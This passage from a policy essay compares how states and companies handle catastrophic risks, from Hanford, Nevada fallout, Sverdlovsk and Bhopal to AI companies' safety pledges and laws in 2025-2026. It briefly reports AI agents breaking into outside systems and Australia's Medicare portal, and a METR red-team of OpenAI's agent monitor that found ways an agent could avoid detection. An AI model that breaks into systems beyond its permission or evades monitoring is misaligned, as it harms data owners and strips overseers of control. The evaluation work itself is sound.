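The improvement may be smaller than she thought. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) corrects several problems in research on emergency shutdowns and finds a much smaller effect, which can't be distinguished from chance without the data from 2008 and 2009. The sales do not seem to have made the reactors measurably more dangerous.

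### State-owned operators elsewhere

Some state-owned operators do very well. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, gathered figures on reactors around the world, including the share of possible output that each country lost to unplanned problems such as equipment failures. These are the averages for 2009 to 2018:

| Country | Main owners of its reactors | Output available | Output lost to unplanned problems |
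|---|---|---|---|
| China | State | 89.0% | 0.9% |
| South Korea | State | 80.8% | 1.5% |
| United States | Mostly private | 90.8% | 1.9% |
| Russia | State | 81.0% | 2.7% |
| France | Mostly state | 75.4% | 8.9% |
| Britain | Mostly a French state-controlled company | 74.6% | 13.3% |

The best and worst figures for unplanned losses both occurred under state ownership, so ownership can't explain much by itself. Britain's reactors also had an unusual design. How a state organizes its companies may matter more. Benson cites Malik and colleagues (2015), who found that breakdowns fell by a quarter after Indian states moved their coal plants into separate companies that the states still owned.

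These figures measure reliability rather than safety, though, and owners or governments supply them themselves. In 2012 and 2013, investigators discovered that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of parts in South Korea's reactors, and prosecutors charged about 100 people. Private ownership doesn't prevent such fraud. Tokyo Electric Power admitted in 2002 that it had falsified inspection records for years.

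Coal mining is a clearer case in favor of state firms. In the early 2000s, China's small village mines, many of them privately run, killed several times as many miners per ton of coal as its large state-owned mines. The state mines had better machinery and trained engineers, so size and money probably explain much of the difference.

### The American weapons plants

The federal government began building nuclear weapons factories in 1943. At Hanford, in Washington State, workers made plutonium and put the radioactive waste in underground tanks that engineers expected to last only a few decades. Dozens of the tanks have since leaked. In December 1949, officials at Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine over the surrounding farms and towns to test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium production. The public learned of the release in 1986.

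The Energy Department expects to pay $538.6 billion to clean up its sites, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). That is about $4,000 per American household, and most of it is for the weapons sites. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) reports that the work could continue until 2122. The federal government's total cleanup bill rose from $212 billion in 1997 to $666 billion in 2024, before adjusting for inflation.

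This is close to a direct test of the idea that governments take care because they will have to pay. The treasury has paid, and will keep paying for most of another century, but that prospect did little to restrain the people who filled the tanks. They were in a hurry to build weapons, and they had retired or died long before the cleanup costs came due. Similarly, the British government expects to spend about £136 billion cleaning up Sellafield, where it made plutonium for its bombs.

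The state deserves some credit for paying for the cleanup. A company that had left the same mess would have gone bankrupt, and the public would have had to deal with it anyway. Companies share the blame, since contractors such as DuPont and General Electric ran Hanford day to day. But they followed the instructions of the government, which had agreed to cover their liabilities.

### Fallout at home

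From 1951 the government also exploded nuclear bombs in the open air in Nevada. Military planners had considered testing inside the country in the late 1940s, but the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons program, had decided it would allow this only in a national emergency. The commission changed its mind because of the first Soviet test in 1949 and the Korean War. Nevada was much closer to the laboratories than the Pacific, where the United States had been testing.

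Wind carried the fallout across the country and rain brought it down, often on pasture. Cows ate the grass, and people drank milk containing radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland. Estimates of the death toll differ greatly. A government study reviewed by National Academies (2003) put it at about 11,000. That figure includes the effects of other countries' tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Links Nuclear Tests, Cancer* (2003).

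Meyers (2021) compared death rates in counties that received different amounts of fallout and concluded, in *Some Unintended Fallout from Defense Policy*, that the Nevada tests caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths. An earlier draft, Meyers (2017), gave a range of 330,000 to 441,000. Meyers counted deaths from every cause, while the government's figure covers only cancer. The true number could be far lower than his estimate, because the paper is still a working paper and scientists are unsure how much harm low doses of radiation do.

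Officials' dishonesty is easier to establish. Before the first series of tests, a flyer told local people to expect no danger outside the bombing range. A 1955 pamphlet denied that fallout was "a serious hazard to any living thing outside the test site". Meyers describes records, released much later, showing that officials knew of the risk and tried to suppress medical research. He also found, in their favor, that most of the other sites they had considered would have exposed more people.

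People who lived downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests sued the government, and in 1984 a federal judge ruled for ten of them. An appeals court overturned the ruling in 1987 because the law protects the government from suits over policy decisions. Congress created a compensation program in 1990, nearly 40 years after the first test. It let the program lapse in June 2024 and revived it a year later, as the journalist Shondiin Silversmith reported.

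By July 2026 the government had approved $3.2 billion for 49,676 claims, including those of uranium miners, according to the Department of Justice's *Awards to Date 07/13/2026* (2026). About $1.7 billion of this was for people downwind. If each death counts as a $10 million loss, $1.7 billion is about 1.5% of the harm from 11,000 deaths, or about 0.05% of the harm from 330,000. The government never prosecuted any official over the fallout.

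In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, partly because the public had become alarmed about fallout. This shows that rival states can give up a dangerous practice together, but by then the American government had been testing in Nevada for 12 years, and the agreement still allowed all three to test underground.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

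On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died. Almost all the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind, and farm animals died as far as 50 kilometers away. The American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues, who mapped the cases in the 1990s, estimated that less than a gram of spores could have caused the outbreak. The city had more than a million people, so many more might have died if the wind had blown in a different direction.

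The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the secret police took the hospital records. Two local pathologists hid their notes and tissue samples, which later helped prove that the victims had inhaled the spores. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party leader in 1979, admitted that the military was responsible. Russia promised pensions to the victims' families that year. There is no public record of anyone going to prison.

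The laboratory was making anthrax weapons in violation of a treaty banning biological weapons, which the Soviet Union had joined and which took effect in 1975. The treaty had no inspectors, so the only people who could have enforced it inside the laboratory worked for the government that was breaking it.

### Bhopal and the Gulf of Mexico

The deadliest industrial accident on record happened at a company's plant in Bhopal, India. On the night of December 2, 1984, about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from the plant. The official death toll is above 5,000, and some estimates exceed 15,000. The plant had been losing money, and its managers had switched off the refrigeration unit that was meant to cool the chemical.

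Union Carbide, an American company, owned just over half of the business that ran the plant. Indian investors, including state financial institutions, owned most of the rest. An American court sent the victims' lawsuits to India, where the government had given itself the sole right to represent them. The government asked for about $3.3 billion and in 1989 accepted $470 million. Union Carbide's shares rose on the news. More than half a million people eventually qualified for compensation, so the settlement came to less than $1,000 each.

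If each life is valued at $10 million, the settlement covered less than 1% of the harm from 5,000 deaths. Union Carbide paid so little because neither country's legal system made it pay more, not because its liability was limited. The company was worth roughly $4 billion and could have paid several times as much. In 2010 an Indian court sentenced seven former managers to two years in prison and released them on bail. Warren Anderson, Union Carbide's former chairman, never returned to India to stand trial.

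BP had a different experience in the United States. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig working on a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. Oil poured into the sea for 87 days. BP spent about $65 billion on cleanup, compensation and penalties, more than a third of what the company had been worth before the accident. Richard Bishop and colleagues later estimated that American households would have paid $17.2 billion to prevent the environmental damage. Fishing and tourism businesses also lost money, but BP may well have paid for all the harm it did.

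Individuals at BP were punished more lightly. The company pleaded guilty to manslaughter and its chief executive lost his job. But prosecutors dropped manslaughter charges against two rig supervisors, and nobody went to prison.

| Disaster | Operator | Deaths | Payment | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada tests | American government | 11,000 to hundreds of thousands | About $1.7 billion to people downwind | None |
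| Sverdlovsk | Soviet military | At least 66 | Pensions, promised 13 years later | None known |
| Bhopal | Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary | More than 5,000 | $470 million | Short sentences for seven managers |
| Deepwater Horizon | BP and its contractors | 11 | About $65 billion, including cleanup | Large fines, but no prison |

BP paid far more than Union Carbide because, like Volkswagen, it had a large American business to protect, and a powerful government was angry with it. The US government had been careless too. The agency that approved BP's well also collected the government's oil revenue, and the Obama administration split the agency up after the spill to separate the two jobs.

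States sometimes punish their own employees severely. A Soviet court sentenced three managers of the Chernobyl nuclear plant to ten years in a labor camp after the 1986 explosion. But the reactor's design had contributed to the accident, and the officials who had kept its flaws secret from the operators did not go to prison.

### Dangerous work and hidden accidents

Four famous disasters can't show how often states and companies have accidents. That would require counting both the laboratories, wells and factories that had accidents and those that didn't.

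Governments also take on work that companies would not. No business had a reason to explode atomic bombs in the desert or grow anthrax for war, and both were dangerous even for a very careful operator. That danger excuses some of the harm, but a state is also responsible for choosing the work. Shavell's distinction between running a plant carelessly and building one that nobody should have built applies to governments too. The Soviet Union could have avoided the Sverdlovsk accident by keeping its promise not to make biological weapons.

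Secrecy probably makes the record of states look better than it is. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals and contaminated a large area. The Soviet government did not admit it until 1989. The CIA learned of the accident within a few years and also kept quiet. Companies hide things too, and doctors in Bhopal complained that Union Carbide told them too little about the gas. But a company usually can't conceal an explosion for 32 years without a government's help.

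The larger studies have a different weakness. They measure everyday behavior, and good everyday behavior doesn't guarantee safety from rare disasters. On the day the Deepwater Horizon exploded, company managers were visiting the rig to praise its crew for seven years without a serious injury. Similarly, a public waterworks that files its test results late isn't necessarily more likely to poison a city. Konisky and Teodoro's results are good evidence that agencies resist regulation, but weak evidence about how they would handle a catastrophic risk.

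### When the operator is its own inspector

The United States offers the closest thing to a fair comparison, because its government and private companies have both run nuclear facilities using related technology. Until the mid-1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress decided that one agency should not do both, and in 1974 it gave the regulation of civilian reactors to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a private company's reactor. The weapons plants went to what became the Energy Department, which still largely regulates the safety of its own nuclear facilities.

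Outsiders found the Department of Energy hard to control. In 1989 the FBI raided its plutonium plant at Rocky Flats, near Denver, seeking evidence of environmental crimes. The contractor, Rockwell, pleaded guilty and paid $18.5 million, but prosecutors charged no individuals at the company or the department. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not fine federal agencies for past violations of two major pollution laws. Within months, Congress amended one of those laws to allow such fines.

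The weapons plants did much more environmental damage than the civilian reactors, but they handled far messier processes under wartime pressure, so self-regulation doesn't explain all of the damage. The U.S. Navy's reactor program shows that a state can regulate itself well. It sets and enforces most of its own safety rules, and by its own count it has gone more than 7,000 reactor-years without an accident.

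Two features of the naval program may explain its success. Its crews live a short walk from the reactors, so they and their commanders would be among the first to suffer from a mistake. Its directors also stay long enough to answer for their decisions. Admiral Hyman Rickover, the first director, ran the program for more than 30 years, and his successors have normally served for eight. At the weapons plants, much of the harm fell on people who lived downwind or had not yet been born, and the officials responsible had usually moved on by the time anyone found out.

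## How have governments and AI companies acted on catastrophic AI risk so far?

We can compare states and companies by what each has given up to make an AI catastrophe less likely, but not yet by the harm their AI has caused, since no AI system has done damage on the scale of Bhopal or the Nevada tests. A chief executive who calls AI dangerous loses little, and may even impress investors with the product's power, but one who delays a model gives rivals time to catch up. Governments can also make speeches without losing anything, but they lose jobs and tax revenue if a law drives AI companies elsewhere.

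### A promise to stop

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that set the safeguards required at each level of AI capability. The company's central promise, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, was to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

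Anthropic's safety commitments placed little burden on the company for more than two years. In May 2025 it turned on its third level of safeguards, including programs that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and it later called the cost reasonable. Pausing would have been a greater burden, but Anthropic had committed to pause only if a model became too dangerous for the available safeguards.

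Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that it could no longer tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it couldn't argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. It also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that a single company might be unable to put the highest safeguards in place. The research organization RAND had concluded that protecting a model from the most capable foreign spies was "currently not possible". An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

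Anthropic's pledge to pause when safeguards are inadequate matters most when adequate ones are out of reach, so the impossibility of the highest safeguards is a strange reason to drop it. Investors valued the company at about $5 billion in 2023 and about $380 billion in February 2026, so it had far more to lose by pausing when it withdrew the pledge than when it made it. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

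Anthropic has replaced the pledge with safety goals that it grades publicly but doesn't treat as binding. It also publishes reports on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside reviewers review some of the reports. The original framework still had some value, because California, New York and the European Union have since required large developers to publish such frameworks. These laws are weaker than Anthropic's original promise, but the company can't withdraw them.

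### Permission to slow down

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favorably. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was leading the AI race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public.

David Sacks, who ran AI policy in the White House until March and still advises President Trump, told Anthropic and OpenAI that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he objected to what the companies wanted in return. In his view, they wanted the government to suspend antitrust law so that they could "form a cartel", and to replace product liability with an approval process.

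Sacks was right that a company can slow down without anyone's permission. His faith in liability is harder to defend because of the judgment-proof problem: a company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little incentive to prevent it. On December 9 the European Union will begin treating standalone software as a product under strict liability, but that can make developers more careful only about accidents they could pay for.

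On November 30, Anthropic slowed its AI development unilaterally. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, describes both Anthropic's own measures and the law he wanted. Anthropic delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January, to improve their alignment and make them harder to steal. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better programs for catching misuse, and began moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

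Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence than an essay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, the delay used up nearly half of it. Its rivals did not obviously follow. The day before, Google DeepMind had credited AI that helps improve itself for the latest leap in its Gemini models, although Hassabis had backed the call for a slowdown in September.

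But Anthropic's owners didn't lose money. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that its shares rose about 7% when the market opened. That is a gain of about $91 billion, based on the company's $1.3 trillion value after its first day of trading. Perhaps investors value safety, or thought a six-week pause wouldn't matter, or hoped that Congress would now restrain everyone else. We can infer little from this about what Anthropic would do if caution made its shares fall.

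Amodei wants the law to require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a wait of 14 days. The difference is a rough measure of how much competition holds the company back. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

He also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Its refusal to let the Defense Department use its models without limits is one example that outsiders can check. He argues that such choices help Anthropic recruit. When people join because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. If this works, engineers can make companies account for harms that shareholders ignore, at least while good engineers are scarce and care about safety.

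OpenAI's actions in September were harder to interpret. Altman said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. That week, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems.

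### Employees and evaluators

Staff at the AI companies have also asked for a slowdown. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. Each signer took little risk, since a company can hardly dismiss hundreds of people for one letter. Resigning is a bigger sacrifice, because employees who leave usually give up a large salary and any shares they have not yet earned. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September over the risk of human extinction, and later spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

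Employees who stay and disagree can also face risks. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. OpenAI denies that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Outsiders can't determine who is right, but the firings may still make other employees hesitate to raise concerns.

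Outside evaluators may tell the public more, because companies have less control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic has given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, nearly the same access as its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can remove some confidential details. OpenAI let two researchers, one of them from METR, spend three weeks testing the system that monitors its own AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves). METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes several ways an agent could avoid detection. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring.

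In this case a company accepted public embarrassment and then fixed some of the problems, as a careful organization would. But the companies choose their evaluators, and Sacks has questioned whether METR is independent of Anthropic. Only a law could stop a company from ending the arrangement.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

Companies also reveal what they want in the laws they propose privately. On October 16 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an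 imminent danger within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

A threshold of $1 billion is low enough to cover almost any catastrophe, but the word "imminent" could leave the government with no power to stop the project in the running example. Nobody knows when that disaster would come, and a court might well decide that a one-in-20 chance at an unknown date isn't imminent.

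In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged Anthropic's leaked draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress, and argued that the draft might make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous model. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry". Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the draft.

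Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, replied that the draft put ideas the company had promoted for months into legal language. He said it didn't include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that everyone in Washington understands a circulated bill as a request, and that Anthropic had therefore shown it would accept weak terms.

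Amodei's November proposals are much stricter. They include mandatory risk assessments, independent testing and the limit on using new models to build stronger ones. He may have meant to ask for all this from the start, or the backlash may have persuaded him to. The private draft deserves at least as much weight as the public essay in judging what a company takes into account, because a company has less reason to manage its image in a document it doesn't expect the public to read.

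### Do the leaders want to shut out rivals?

According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning companies' use of regulation to serve themselves. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raised the same suspicion, that the companies want to cement their position and block newcomers. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) thought the word "capture" was unnecessary because the big companies had created the rules themselves.

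Some of the proposals would suit large firms. If audits and risk assessments cost $50 million a year, that would equal 0.005% of a trillion-dollar company's value but 5% of a $1 billion start-up's. The start-up might give up, and its backers might sell it to one of the leading firms.

Anthropic's own waiting period, by contrast, applies only after it trains a model that advances the frontier. If the law did the same, a start-up with a weaker model could keep working while the leaders waited. A company that cared only about its lead would not ask for such a law unless it feared that a rival was about to overtake it.

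The other explanation is that the companies are stuck in the kind of race that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues modeled, and would welcome a limit that bound everyone. We would expect a firm in that position to ask for a law while refusing to slow down much alone, but we would expect the same of a firm that wants credit for caution without giving anything up.

The two motives can exist together, and a legislator doesn't need to know which is stronger. It matters more whether a rule reduces the danger and whether it exempts small firms that don't add to it. The companies also disagree about which rules they want, which suggests they aren't acting as a cartel, since a cartel would presumably agree on its own regulation. For example, Anthropic disagrees with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months (The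 Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*).

### Washington asks for a promise

On September 29, 2026, Trump brought the heads of the main AI companies to the White House to sign a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by their boards. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Basu described it as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Amodei called it only "a start", and Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

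The accord delayed no investment, required no inspectors and left the president free to claim success. Trump's gain share is higher because, as Basu notes, he increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy.

The federal government had earlier reduced its own powers. In January 2025 Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. That December he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress has been less hostile to the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. But senators have found it harder to pass an AI law of their own than to protect state laws. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that Amodei's November proposals met a chilly reception outside his company.

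California has more at stake than almost any other government, since most of the frontier companies have their headquarters there and their employees' taxes help fund its budget. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strong AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a weaker one, SB 53, in September 2025. Large developers must now publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect employees who reveal dangers. The state can't use the law to stop a release, and the largest fine is $1 million per violation, a millionth of the value of a trillion-dollar company. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Its governor had negotiated the largest fine down from $30 million to $3 million.

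These laws make it harder for companies to hide a problem, but the fines are too small to change their financial decisions. A firm that expected to gain $95 billion from a model would not give it up to avoid a fine of a few million dollars. Both governors accepted some conflict with a rich industry but kept the fines low.

### Governments with less to lose

The European Union has gone further. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce their largest risks, and the European Commission can now fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing other parts of the act, which cover uses of AI such as hiring and lending, because it was worried about the cost to European businesses.

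Europe has few frontier developers, so its strict rules for them fall mainly on American firms, while the rules it wanted to postpone would have burdened European ones. We would expect this pattern if governments count gains as well as harms.

Australia is in a similar position. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and the government is preparing stricter rules, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The breach had a known culprit and identifiable victims, and it involved a service that nearly every voter uses. Australia also receives very little of OpenAI's profit, so its ministers have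 a low gain share. They would have more to lose if stricter rules put access to the best models at risk, but no company has yet left a rich country over safety rules of this kind.

China's government has required companies to submit public chatbots for approval since 2023. The reviews cover many dangers but concentrate on political content, so they show more about how quickly the state can control AI when it feels threatened than about how much it fears a global catastrophe. In October 2026, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology that companies have already released openly and doesn't cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website. These controls would cost Chinese firms some sales,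 but they seem better suited to protecting an advantage than to preventing a disaster.

International statements have required even less. On November 9 France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, has no power to make countries agree on a global framework, but two weeks later he asked them to do so within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

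Shared alerts might be useful, since Australia waited three months to hear about its own breach, and weak agreements sometimes lead to stronger ones. But a government that refuses to sign even a promise without deadlines shows how little it is willing to give up to reduce the risk.

On December 1, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed attempt, although nobody was defending the network and a setup error had given the models extra access. Officials need this kind of information to estimate the risk. However, the institute cannot stop a release, so its findings matter only if ministers or the company act on them.

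### Should the state own the companies?

The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett want governments to consider nationalizing parts of the AI industry, as they have done with nuclear weapons and central banks. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) summarizes their case that AI could help someone design a lethal pathogen or disrupt power grids, that a few companies could turn economic power into political power, and that the public paid for much of the early research. They assume that a state that owned the technology would take into account the harm that private owners ignore.

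A government doesn't have to buy the whole company to change its incentives. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own half of each large AI company, and officials in the Trump administration have reportedly discussed taking stakes as well. Suppose that the project in the running example had only a 2% chance of disaster. Its expected gain would be $98 billion and its expected harm $200 billion, so nobody should run it. With a tax rate of 20%, as before, a finance minister who cared only about the budget would decide as follows:

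| Government's stake in the company | Expected gain to the treasury | Expected loss to the treasury | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 billion | $40 billion | Refuses |
| 10% | $27 billion | $42 billion | Refuses |
| 50% | $59 billion | $50 billion | Proceeds |
| 100% | $98 billion | $60 billion | Proceeds |

As with the Intel stake, limited liability holds down the treasury's extra loss, so public ownership makes this minister more reckless. A government that owned a company outright might feel obliged to pay every victim in full. The expected loss would then be $200 billion, and the minister would refuse. So the case for nationalization depends on officials accepting responsibility for far more than the law would make them pay, and the history of the Nevada tests gives little reason to expect that.

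Khanna would rather have the state act as a referee than an owner. He points out that a government can secure uranium but not software that people have already copied onto millions of laptops, and he would limit any debate about nationalization to the few firms that build frontier models. Even there, he expects state ownership to produce safer but slower and less capable AI, because bureaucracies favor caution over experiment. Ordinary bureaucracies often do, but those that built the first nuclear weapons did not, because they thought they were in a race. His case for refereeing is stronger than his description of bureaucrats, since a referee receives a smaller share of the gains than an owner.

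Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) opposes both full and partial government ownership of AI companies. Thierer fears that officials would favor particular firms and technical approaches, and that competition, innovation and free speech would suffer. He prefers broad taxes and regulations that apply to everyone. This approach assumes that competition and general laws will make companies careful enough, which is reasonable for harms that companies can pay for. But Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and named competitors as a reason.

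### One project or several

A government could also merge the leading Western AGI efforts into a single project. Supporters hope this would end the race between companies and better protect the technology from theft. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson concluded that the overall effect was very unclear, but their best guess was that merging would do more harm than good.

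They agree that a merged project would reduce racing within the West. But regulation could also reduce some of it, and companies now have reasons to publish safety research and look for faults in each other's systems. The effect on China is uncertain. Pooling all the West's computers might give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to go slowly at the most dangerous stage. China might respond by merging its own projects, and more spies would try to steal from the American one. If beating China was the reason for the merger, politicians would also find it harder to justify a pause, however long the lead.

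Hadshar and Davidson worry most about the concentration of power. With a single project, fewer outsiders would have the knowledge or motive to expose misconduct, and a small group might use the technology to seize control of the country. A law could impose checks, but they ask what would stop a sufficiently powerful project from ignoring those checks. METR could examine OpenAI partly because OpenAI has competitors, customers and a government above it. Someone who favors a single project has to assume that its leaders would be careful without any of these pressures.

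### Two vetoes

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) would leave development to one or more companies whose shares people and governments everywhere could buy, under rules set by the host country. A company could decline to build or sell something it thought harmful. The host government could also block a development or sale, or halt work on stronger models until the company met the government's safety standards.

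A project would then go ahead only if neither the company nor the government vetoed it, so decisions would be at least as careful as those of the more careful party. In the running example, the trillion-dollar company would proceed, but an official with four years left in office would stop it. An official with two years left would also approve the project, so the second veto would make no difference. Two vetoes help most when the company and the government make different mistakes, but a race with China could lead both to make the same mistake.

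Bostrom sees another weakness on the company's side. If several companies compete, one that turns down a profitable but harmful product may lose the business to another. He notes that this favors a single company, or very few, although he doesn't choose between the two versions. But a single company would bring back some of the concentration of power that worries Hadshar and Davidson.

A national project ignores foreigners, and wide share ownership is meant to reduce that problem. Bostrom estimates that share ownership worldwide, though very unequal, is less unequal than ownership of a project that belonged only to Americans. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything, he puts share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92 and an American state project at 0.96. He also expects shareholders to care about more than profit when a product could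 change or end their own lives.

This could raise the company's harm share, but wide ownership would also raise gain shares. Bostrom wants powerful people and foreign governments to hold large stakes so that they will defend the company against seizure. The same stakes would give them a reason to oppose a regulator who wanted to halt the company's most profitable work. He assumes that the host government would still be able to refuse the company permission, even while many of the people it listens to were getting rich from its approval.

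Bostrom describes the present arrangement as a rough version of his model. Anthropic's share sale in November brought the arrangement closer to that model by letting far more people own part of a frontier company, but few of them gained any influence over the company. The seven founders still hold a majority of the votes, so they control the company's veto.
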